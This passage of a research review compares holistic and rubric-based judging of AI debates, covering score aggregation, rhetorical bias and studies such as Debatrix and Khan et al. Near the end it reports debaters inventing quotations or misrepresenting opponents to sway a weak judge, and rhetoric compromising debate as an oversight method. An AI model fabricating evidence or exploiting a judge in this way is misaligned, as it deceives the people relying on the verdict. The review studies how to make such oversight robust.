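| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

On BioTAQ, the list of items reduced errors for the three smaller models and increased them for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, though most of these differences are well within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria at once. On TwistDNA, the single rubric did better with all five models.

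Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric with every model on both sets where the researchers tried it. On school essays, switching from the single rubric to decomposition raised GPT-4.1's error only from 0.134 to 0.136, but raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 0.136 to 0.180. These results are weak evidence about checklists, because the criteria were still graded qualities, such as critical thinking on a scale from one to six. The weights also came from only 85 artificial essays, with structure and coherence making up 49% of the total and evidence only 15%. Human experts had marked the essays holistically, which may have favoured a method that did the same.

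In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) studied when a checklist is worth using. They tested eight judges and six ways of writing checklists, including longer and shorter lists and items that mention the expected answer. Each judge evaluated every case ten times without a checklist. The researchers then used a checklist only where the judge's verdicts had been inconsistent.

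In pairwise judging, this selective approach often beat both using a checklist every time and never using one. The differences were statistically significant in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, compared with none of the 48 when judges scored each answer separately. No single way of writing checklists was best for every judge or task.

The quality of the human labels may explain part of the contrast, since even a better judge would struggle to match inconsistent scores. People agreed on more than 90% of the 885 pairs, but the experts who scored the 250 separate answers agreed much less, with correlations of 0.35 on easier tasks and 0.52 on harder ones.

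Furuhashi and colleagues reviewed by hand 102 checklist items that had reduced agreement with human scores, and considered more than 85% of them usable. Many also overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. A checklist can therefore lower agreement with human scores because the raters overlooked something or applied their own criteria inconsistently.

In debate, the selective approach would use the checklist only for close calls. It would miss some of the cases that matter most, because a judge who always prefers the more polished side gives consistent verdicts and would never trigger the checklist.

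### Direct tests of style are rare

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy or agreement. A checklist could improve both by giving the judge knowledge it lacked, without reducing the effect of polish on the verdict. A direct test would vary only how the arguments are presented and check whether the verdict changes less with a checklist than with an equally detailed holistic prompt.

Zhang did something close to this on a small scale, adding a sentence of padding to 40 TruthfulQA answers and 50 ASQA answers. Across two judges, the padding changed 6 of 180 verdicts when the judge broke up the answer and 7 of 180 when it judged holistically, but the test was too small to rule out a modest difference between the methods. It was also a very easy test, because the added sentence stated that it was stylistic filler and both sets of instructions told the judge to ignore style.

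Soumik has released 375 controlled pairs of answers for measuring judges' biases. Running a checklist and a matched holistic prompt on the pairs that differ only in presentation would be a much harder test.

A checklist whose items concern appearances could be as easy to exploit as the rubric that Li and colleagues targeted with dressed-up answers. "Does the argument cite research?" has a definite answer, but an argument can pass with an irrelevant citation. To answer "Does the cited passage support the claim?", the judge has to read the passage.

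## How criterion scores become a decision between two sides

A judge can score every item on a rubric correctly and still pick the wrong side, because the scores don't determine a winner until someone combines them. Feuer and colleagues found that when a language-model judge combines the scores itself, its verdict may not follow from them. A developer can prevent this by having a program combine the scores with a fixed rule, but that rule then determines how far a tidy layout can make up for missing evidence.

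### The weighted average

Most rubrics use a weighted average. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each of *k* criteria has a weight *w* and a score *c*, which is 1 if the text meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

The formula works equally well for graded marks. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. A penalty lowers the numerator, but the denominator includes only positive weights. In a debate, the program calculates a score for each side, and the side with the higher score wins.

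The formula assumes that strengths offset weaknesses. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1 and optional ones 0.3, so an answer that missed one essential criterion could more than make up for it by meeting four optional ones. It also assumes that criteria do not interact, so an extra mark for organization adds the same amount whether the evidence is excellent or worthless.

Both assumptions cause trouble in the invented debate about whether 2,021 is prime, where side A lists thirteen correct divisions but stops one prime too early, and side B gives the factors 43 and 47. Suppose a judge marks each side out of five:

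| Criterion | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | 5 | 3 |
| Development | 5 | 2 |
| Clarity | 4 | 5 |
| Evidence | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 15 |

Every mark is defensible and the judge scored the evidence correctly, yet A wins because its five-mark lead on organization and development outweighs B's four-mark lead on clarity and evidence. A's orderly page affected the verdict through this total. There is no halo effect, since the page did not raise A's evidence mark.

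Counting evidence one and a half times as much as the other criteria would fix this result, with B winning by 17.5 to 17. But whoever writes the rubric has to choose the weights before seeing the debate. If B had written its multiplication so untidily that it got only one mark for organization, evidence would need more than double weight for B to win.

### Equal weights with unequal influence

The stated weights do not fully determine how much each criterion affects the decision. If a judge gives nearly every debater a four for evidence but uses the whole range for organization, organization will decide most debates even when the weights are equal.

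In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language-model judges that give continuous scores. Each score was the log of the ratio between the judge's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to a criterion. For each criterion, they calculated the gap in average score between texts that met it and texts that did not. A criterion's real influence on the total is its weight multiplied by this gap. With the judge Mistral-7B, the gap averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9, so some criteria counted far more than others.

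Fan and colleagues tried to equalize the criteria's influence by using the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, but the rankings got worse. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. This was partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its random errors. The unequal influence had been useful because it gave less weight to criteria on which the judge was indecisive.

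Giving more influence to the criteria a judge is surer about could be harmful in a debate. A judge may be very sure whether a speech has a clear structure and much less sure whether its evidence supports its conclusion. Structure would then count for more than evidence, even if the rubric gave them the same weight. Fan and colleagues' remedy sets the same limit on how much each criterion can contribute to the difference between two texts, and it ranked answers better than the other methods they tried.

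### Making evidence decisive

A rubric can also make one criterion decisive. The judge might compare the sides on evidence first and use the other criteria only to break a tie. B then wins the debate over 2,021, because it scored five on evidence and A scored two. The rubric can instead use a gate, which sets a minimum score on an essential criterion and gives a total of zero to any side that falls below it. If the minimum for evidence is three, A's total drops from 16 to zero.

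Developers already use gates. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, keeps the weighted average if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and otherwise sets the score to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a slightly looser gate, which gives an answer zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two.

These gates address the assumption that strengths offset weaknesses, while *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses the assumption that criteria do not interact. Its method maps which criteria depend on which others and adjusts the scores for those dependencies before adding them up. In a debate, a side might then get little credit for explaining a source well if the source did not support that side's claim.

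*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of combining criterion scores for medical advice. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Under a weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its key advice if a medical term was added.

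The researchers then put the same criteria, word for word, into groups that earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in the group. Merely mentioning an item now lowered the score by 0.3 points instead of raising it. But deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. Many answers may already have failed the group containing the advice, so deleting it could not reduce their credit for that group.

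A decisive criterion also makes the verdict depend heavily on one score. If evidence is the decisive criterion and a confident tone leads the judge to overrate one side's evidence, good marks for the other side's logic cannot correct the mistake. Decisive criteria are therefore safest when the judge can check the answer, such as the result of a multiplication.

### Averaging polish along with substance

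Supporters of rubrics often argue that adding up several scores cancels out errors. A simple model shows which errors cancel. Suppose that each criterion score is

score = 0.5 × substance + 0.5 × surface + noise

Substance is the merit of the argument, surface is its polish, and noise is whatever varies by chance from one score to the next. All the terms are independent and have a variance of 1. The variance of one score is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, so the score has a correlation of 0.5/√1.5, or 0.41, with substance and the same correlation with surface.

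Averaging five such scores reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.2 but leaves the substance and surface parts unchanged, because they are the same in all five. The average therefore correlates with both substance and surface at 0.5/√0.7, or 0.60. It measures the argument's merit better than a single score does, but its measurement of polish improves equally. Adding more criteria of the same kind would raise both correlations toward a limit of 0.71.

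The result changes if surface has no effect on the scores for some criteria, perhaps because those criteria are questions with definite answers. If this is true of two of the five, the surface part of the average falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the correlation with substance rises to 0.68, and the correlation with surface falls back to 0.41.

If the terms follow normal distributions, the model also gives the chance that the total favours the side with more substance. In the table, "agreement" is the correlation between two judges who respond to substance and surface in the same way but have independent noise.

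| Score used | Correlation with substance | Correlation with surface | Agreement | Picks the better side when it is more polished | Picks the better side when it is less polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 77% | 50% |
| Average of five | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 91% | 50% |
| Average of five, two of which ignore surface | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 87% | 60% |

Going from one criterion to five makes the judge more accurate only in debates where the better side is also more polished. When the worse side is more polished, the judge does no better than chance with either one criterion or five. Using two criteria that ignore surface polish raises accuracy in those debates to 60%. It also lowers agreement between judges from 0.71 to 0.63, so choosing the rubric with the higher agreement would mean choosing the one that polish sways more.

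Real judging is more complicated than this. Good arguers may also write well, polish can affect some criteria more than others, and averaging removes less noise if a judge's chance errors are not independent.

### Fixed rules and expert judgment

The case for a fixed rule comes mainly from research on prediction. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' forecasts with those from statistical formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two approaches as different ways of combining the same data. In clinical combination, a person thinks the information over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, while in mechanical combination a formula produces the answer.

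In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argues that people are good at choosing what information to look at and coding it, but bad at combining it. One example is a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' codings did.

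Dawes also found that the formula does not need good weights. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes in five studies. The "copy of the judges" is a formula fitted to the judges' decisions, and the random weights vary randomly in size but always have the correct sign.

| Prediction | Judges | Copy of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
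| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value assigned to an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every study, and even random weights did at least as well as the judges. A formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a person may weigh grades heavily for one applicant and a reference letter for the next. Modest changes to the weights make little difference as long as the criteria do not work against each other. In the model above, the best possible weights are 1.75 times as large for criteria unaffected by surface as for the others, but they raise the correlation with substance only from 0.68 to 0.69.

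Later reviews support Meehl and Dawes, though the advantage of mechanical methods is smaller in some areas. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), found that these methods were about 10% more accurate on average across studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in 33–47% of them. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), combined 25 samples from work and education. Formulas' predictions correlated with job performance at 0.44 and experts' at 0.28, even though the experts sometimes had extra information. The correlations were 0.58 and 0.48 for students' grades, and 0.47 and 0.46 for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree.

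Dawes's reasoning needs care when a judge's impression may influence the scores. If *m* standardized criteria correlate with an outcome at an average of *r*, and with one another at an average of *q*, their average correlates with the outcome at *mr* / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*q*). Dawes uses this formula to show that an average predicts an outcome better than its parts typically do. The formula holds for anything the criteria correlate with, so an average can also correlate with polish more strongly than its parts typically do. Many of the inputs in Dawes's studies were test scores and past grades, which a judge's impression of the applicant could not change, whereas a debate judge's impression of a side can change the marks for evidence and logic.

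Adding criterion scores can work well even when the criteria interact. In Yntema and Torgerson's ellipse study, people estimated a value that the experimenters had calculated by multiplying size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. The value therefore depended entirely on interactions, yet a simple sum of the three properties correlated with it at 0.97. Dawes explains that a sum works well if a higher score on each criterion always predicts a better outcome, whatever the other scores are.

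Some debate criteria do not meet this condition. Developing a sound argument more fully helps it, but developing an unsound one may only make a gap harder to find. A correlation of 0.97 over many cases also allows for mistakes in individual cases, and a debate judge needs to pick the right winner in each debate.

Language-model judges may also be better than people at combining criteria. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using as the reward either a fixed weighted sum of criterion scores or a holistic score that the judge gave after reading the rubric. The holistic score produced the strongest results overall. The researchers describe fixed sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

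*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found much the same in medicine. It tested models on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. Models scored 26.0 after training with a weighted sum, 34.9 with grouped criteria and 36.7 with a holistic score based on the same list. The untrained model scored 54.1, so all three rewards made the answers worse by this measure. Neither experiment tested who should win a debate, but both give reason not to assume that Dawes's findings about people apply to language models.

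### Delaying the overall verdict

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony propose a compromise in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Decision-makers choose a handful of criteria in advance, assess each one separately on the facts, and discuss the overall decision only once they have all the scores. They then make that decision by judgment rather than by formula. This is meant to stop an early impression from affecting how they interpret later facts.

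The proposal builds on interviews that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits holistic ratings, which predicted success poorly. Kahneman had them separately score six attributes, such as punctuality and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. An intuitive rating that interviewers made after scoring the attributes was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best prediction.

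Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights because such weights leave no room for interactions between criteria, but they recommend judging make-or-break criteria first. For a new technology, for example, whether it works at all matters more than its cost. They offer little evidence from business decisions, and say it will take years to measure the effects at a venture capital firm that adopted a similar process.

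Researchers on essay marking have recommended the opposite order. In Singer and LeMahieu's *The Effect of Scoring Order* (2011), trained teachers scored 257 papers by pupils in grades 6–8. Some gave a holistic score before scoring six traits, such as ideas and organization. Others scored the traits first, and the rest gave only one kind of score. The table shows the average scores on a six-point scale.

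| Task | Average trait score | Average holistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, then holistic | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| Holistic, then traits | 2.86 | 2.77 |
| Only one kind of score | 2.81 | 2.79 |

Holistic scores were higher when raters gave them after the trait scores, and almost the same as usual when raters gave them before. Singer and LeMahieu conclude that raters who have to give both should start with the holistic score, to keep it independent.

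However, the order may not have caused the difference. Teachers who scored the traits first gave them an average of 3.11, while those who scored only the traits gave 2.81. Neither group had given a holistic score at that point, so order cannot explain the gap between them. Only six teachers scored the traits first, and they may have been more lenient. If so, they were not more lenient on grammar and spelling, where all the groups' averages were within 0.03 points of one another.

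While scoring, one of the teachers commented on the traits for two pages of transcript, then gave the holistic score a single sentence. A teacher who had started with the holistic score felt some pressure to make the trait scores match it. A holistic verdict given after the trait scores may therefore be little more than an informal sum of them, while one given first may influence them.

Singer and LeMahieu's recommendation also depends on their goal, which was for the holistic score to match the one a reader would give without thinking about traits. In a debate, rhetoric may have swayed that first impression, so a change after the judge has examined the evidence could be an improvement.

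Singer and LeMahieu describe a deeper objection from supporters of holistic scoring, who think the parts of a text can combine into something better or worse than their sum. This is particularly true of arguments, whose force depends on how the parts fit together. A debater may cite excellent evidence and reason carefully but prove a slightly different claim from the one in dispute. Separate scores for evidence and reasoning could then both be high and correct, even though the argument fails.

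A rubric can include a criterion for whether the evidence and reasoning together establish the answer. But this is very close to asking who won, so the judge's score on it may in effect be a holistic verdict. A delayed verdict deals with the problem more openly, since the judge can overrule the total for a stated reason. But it also lets rhetoric influence the decision again if the reason is only that one side still seems more convincing.

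### Comparing the sides on each criterion

A judge can also skip the separate marks and decide which side is better on each criterion. In the debate over 2,021, A is better on organization and development, while B is better on clarity and evidence. If each criterion counts as one vote, the debate is a tie instead of a 16–15 win for A.

This method doesn't count the size of each lead. B's one-mark lead on clarity counts as much as A's three-mark lead on development. This limits how much A can gain from extreme thoroughness, but it also means that B's large lead on evidence counts no more than a slight lead on layout would. A judge could record how much better one side is on each criterion, but the results would then depend again on how the judge uses the scale.

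Voting by criterion can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose three arguments get these marks:

| Argument | Evidence | Logic | Replies to objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Y beats X on logic and replies, X beats Z on evidence and logic, and Z beats Y on evidence and replies. The judge is consistent on every criterion, yet no argument beats both of the others. Pointwise totals cannot form a cycle like this if the judge scores each argument only once. Here all three arguments tie at six marks.

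Such a circle can appear when a developer ranks several debaters or picks the best of several speeches, but not in a debate with two sides. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports circles in holistic pairwise verdicts on chatbot answers. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they occurred for 4–8% of questions, most often when the three chatbots were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23%.

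Much of the problem came from judges favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. But GPT-4-Turbo still produced some circles on questions where swapping the answers never changed its preference. The researchers suggest that it was applying different unstated criteria to different pairs, which would produce circles much as the votes on X, Y and Z do. Giving the judge a checklist reduced the number of circles only slightly.

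When verdicts form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, a ranking depends on whom each competitor faces. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 chatbots by their win rates against a single opponent, and only 20% kept the same rank across every choice of opponent. They recommend comparing every pair of competitors and estimating each one's overall strength from all the results. This gives a stable order, but if the judge favored polish in every comparison, the estimated strengths would reflect that preference too.

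## Scoring debates by criteria

Each side in a debate looks for flaws in the other's case, whereas an essay marker has to find flaws without help. A debate rubric can therefore include criteria that wouldn't suit an essay, such as whether a side answered the strongest objection or described its opponent's claims accurately. The judge also has to name a winner, even if both sides argued badly.

Competitive debaters usually defend an assigned side, often on a policy question with no agreed answer, and the judge decides who debated better. AI debate, by contrast, needs judges who can tell which side is right. A model may pick the same winners as experienced debate judges by applying their standards of good debating and still be unable to do this.

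### Unanswered points

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used five criteria for 60 policy debates between language models. Debaters had to quote and address each disagreement, give good evidence, explain every logical step, respond to all major opposing arguments, and show why their own points mattered more. Prasad and Nguyen also told debaters that any argument they failed to answer would count as conceded.

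That rule encourages debaters to reply, but it can lead to a wrong verdict. In the debate over whether 2,021 is prime, suppose side A answers B's factors by claiming that 43 × 47 is 2,011, and B does not reply. Under the rule, B has conceded the point and probably the debate, although any judge who does the multiplication will see that A is wrong. The rule also gives debaters a reason to make more claims than their opponents have room to answer.

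The evidence criterion has a similar weakness. It ranks specific statistics and named examples above general ones, but a judge who cannot look anything up cannot tell whether a statistic is real, so a specific but invented figure could earn full marks.

The instructions also told debaters that the judge "will ignore speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation", though a judge may not be able to do so. The jury consisted of six language-model judges, two copies each of three models, and it was unanimous in 38.3% of decisions. Six judges voting at random would be unanimous only about 3% of the time, so the judges were responding to something in the debates. But the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, and Prasad and Nguyen could not explain why. Since the debates had no known answers, they also could not check the verdicts, and they did not rely on the verdicts for their main findings.

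### Criteria that reward presentation

Many debate rubrics deliberately reward presentation. On DebateArt, a website where members debate in writing and other members vote, argument is worth three points, sources two, and legibility and conduct two combined. A debater who loses on argument can therefore still win four points to three by winning every other category. This is probably rare, because voters usually score sources and legibility as ties.

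Research on argument quality also covers presentation. In 2017, Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues grouped the qualities of an argument under logic, rhetoric and dialectic. An argument's logical quality depends on whether its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Its rhetorical quality depends on whether it persuades its audience, and includes credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and arrangement. Its dialectical quality depends on how much it helps settle the dispute, including how well it deals with objections.

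These categories suit research into what makes arguments work, but an argument can be rhetorically excellent and still have a false conclusion. A judge who wants to know which side is right needs the logical and dialectical criteria, and clarity to the extent that it makes claims easier to check.

Rubrics for AI debaters often mix all three kinds. *InspireDebate* (2025) scores debates on emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement, relevance, logical validity and factual accuracy, so half of its six criteria concern presentation. If the criteria had equal weights, high scores for presentation could offset a low score for factual accuracy.

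A judge that is free to weigh several criteria may favour some over others. In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) told GPT-4 to consider clarity, factual accuracy and evidence, rebuttals, logical consistency, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence, then name a winner. When they asked for the main reason behind each decision, clarity and coherence were the most decisive. The researchers note that language models can assess such qualities more easily than factual accuracy. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but the answers suggest that listing factual accuracy among the criteria does not make it count for much.

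Three student volunteers each judged 50 of these debates and agreed with GPT-4 in 81.3% of cases. The questions were open, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, so the agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The students may have rewarded clarity and coherence too.

### Debatrix

*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing overall and criterion-based judging on the same debates. The system was built because language models of the time had difficulty processing a long debate in one go. It reads one speech at a time and writes an analysis of it, using its analyses of the earlier speeches as context. It does this separately for argument, sources and language. The model then summarises the separate analyses, scores each debater and names a winner.

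Liang and colleagues tested Debatrix on 100 DebateArt debates and 22 debates from international university competitions. They also tested versions without the speech-by-speech reading, the separate criteria, or both. All the versions used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers also compared them with GPT-4 judging the whole debate at once.

For DebateArt, the table gives the root mean square error, with a win for one side coded as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win for the other side as 1. Lower is better. The university debates each had four teams, and the judge was counted as correct if it picked any team that the human panel had advanced.

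| Method | Separate criteria | Speech by speech | Error on DebateArt | Correct on university debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | No | 0.500 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | Yes | 0.486 | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | No | 0.449 | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (full Debatrix) | Yes | Yes | 0.422 | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 | No | No | 0.448 | 34.9% |

Scoring by separate criteria reduced the model's error on DebateArt from 0.500 to 0.449 without speech-by-speech reading, and from 0.486 to 0.422 with it. This is good evidence that separate criteria helped the model predict the vote. But DebateArt picks winners by a weighted average of votes on separate criteria, so the model was following the procedure that had produced the results it was predicting.

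The error is hard to interpret. Of the 100 debates, 93 had a winner, so a judge who called every debate a tie would have an error of √(0.93 × 0.25), or 0.48. A judge who always named a winner and was right slightly more than three times in four would have the same error. On the argument criterion alone, Debatrix had an error of 0.475, almost the same as that of a judge who called every debate a tie. Its better overall result may therefore have little to do with judging the arguments well.

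The university debate results are weaker than they look. Choosing either of two teams counted as correct in 16 of the debates, and only one team was correct in the other six, so picking a team at random would succeed 43% of the time. With only 22 debates, Debatrix's 51.5% is not clearly better than that, and always picking the team that opened for the opposition would have been right 73% of the time. Some of the lowest scores in the table come from debates that were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo to finish judging. GPT-4 nearly always chose the team that spoke last.

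### Agreement with human judges

Later models need less help to read a long text. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models score 631 opening speeches from one to five. Fifteen people had already rated each speech on the same scale. The models judged each speech holistically, without comparing it to an opponent's. Some models agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, and models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did worst.

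The collection included speeches by GPT-2, an early language model. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that these speeches may flow better than some of the others but have weaker arguments. Qwen-72B, one of the models that agreed best with people, gave them about 1.5 on average, almost two points below the human ratings. People may have been too generous to fluent text with little substance, in which case a model that agreed with them more closely would have been a worse judge. Or Qwen may have been too harsh on machine-written speeches, which it marked down more than human ones.

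The strongest judges also preferred speeches by GPT-4.1 to those by expert human debaters. In its explanations, one judge most often praised the GPT-4.1 speeches for being coherent and clear. No people rated those speeches, so the preference could reflect better arguments, smoother prose or both.

Agreement between models is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) had several models judge debate replies by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably brief. The judges often agreed strongly, partly because models from the same family tend to agree. But estimates of accuracy based on this agreement did not reliably match the official scores, and the gap was largest for quality, the maxim of truthfulness.

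### Better scores for the losing arguments

Criterion scores can also contradict overall verdicts. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. The researchers first asked each model for its own view several times, in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently.

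Claude 3.5 Haiku gave each debate a holistic verdict, and all four models did better when they defended the position they had previously favoured. The researchers then gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one that matched the model's earlier view and one that opposed it. For each pair, GPT-5-chat chose which argument was more relevant, which was clearer, which had better evidence, and which attacked the opponent more. It tended to choose the argument that opposed the model's earlier view, most consistently on relevance and clarity.

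An analytic rubric built from these criteria might therefore have picked different winners from the holistic judge. The researchers suggest that defending a position one does not hold may take more elaborate arguments, as lying does for people. Another possibility is that Haiku already shared many of the debaters' views. It usually chose the same position on a question whichever models were debating, and the researchers think its prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts.

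The study cannot show which method was better, because the questions have no known answers and the two methods used different judges, who read whole debates in one case and single arguments out of context in the other. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a holistic judge would choose the side with high marks for relevance, clarity and evidence.

### When persuasion helps the judge

Persuasive debaters can help judges find the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a short story that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of language-model judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. In consultancy, a comparison condition where one model argued for a single answer and was wrong half the time, accuracy was 54%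 for model judges and 78% for human judges.

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This selection did not use the correct answers, yet judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the side with the correct answer improved more. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because no opponent was there to expose a persuasive wrong answer.

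The rules of these debates removed several of the usual advantages of presentation. Each argument was limited to 150 words, so a debater could not win by length. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotations that passed. Khan and colleagues expect that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right. Their result is therefore good evidence that persuasion can serve the truth when length is limited and evidence is easy to verify, but weaker evidence about debates without these safeguards.

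More recent results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debates about little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

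*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some model judges and not others. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a second model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher when it heard from both models than when it heard only from the one that gave the answer, on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally. In the other two pairings, adding the second model made no difference.

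In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. A rubric item such as "Does the critic's example really make the program fail?" might prompt the judge to check, though the researchers did not test one.

Judges need to check debaters' claims because debaters may make things up. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one debater routinely invented quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, which easily swayed a weakened judge. Giving the opponent another speech to reply made the judge more reliable. The judge could also use a checklist item to verify, from the transcript, that a quotation appears in the other side's speech.

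### Rhetoric in debates with known answers

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how rhetoric sways the judge of a debate. They had language models debate four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four techniques: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge's opinion, logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, or extra length. Each technique helped the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others.

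Each of 369 people read one debate and chose one culprit. On average, a technique shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so a side was about 17 points more likely to win when it used a technique than when its opponent did. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

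The techniques may be less effective in ordinary debates, because before the experiment the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of the effect of length may have been legitimate.

A language-model judge had also checked every debate against a rubric adapted from Public Forum, an American format for school debates. The researchers used the rubric only to screen out poor debates, and both sides had to pass for a debate to be used. Arguments they had deliberately filled with fallacies still passed.

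The participants' comments offer some support for more specific criteria. Among the 242 people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who correctly identified which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who did not. These are only associations, since more careful readers may both notice physical evidence and reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues propose having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, but did not test this.

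### A comparison nobody has published

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have given the same debates, on questions with known answers, to some judges who use a holistic verdict and others who use an analytic rubric. Debatrix compared the two methods on the same debates, but checked the results against votes and panel decisions. Khan et al. and Liu et al. used questions with known answers, but only holistic verdicts. In *R-Debater* (2025), 20 university debaters scored debate statements on the six criteria from *InspireDebate* and then picked an overall favourite. However, the topics had no correct answers, and scoring the criteria first may have influenced the debaters' choice.

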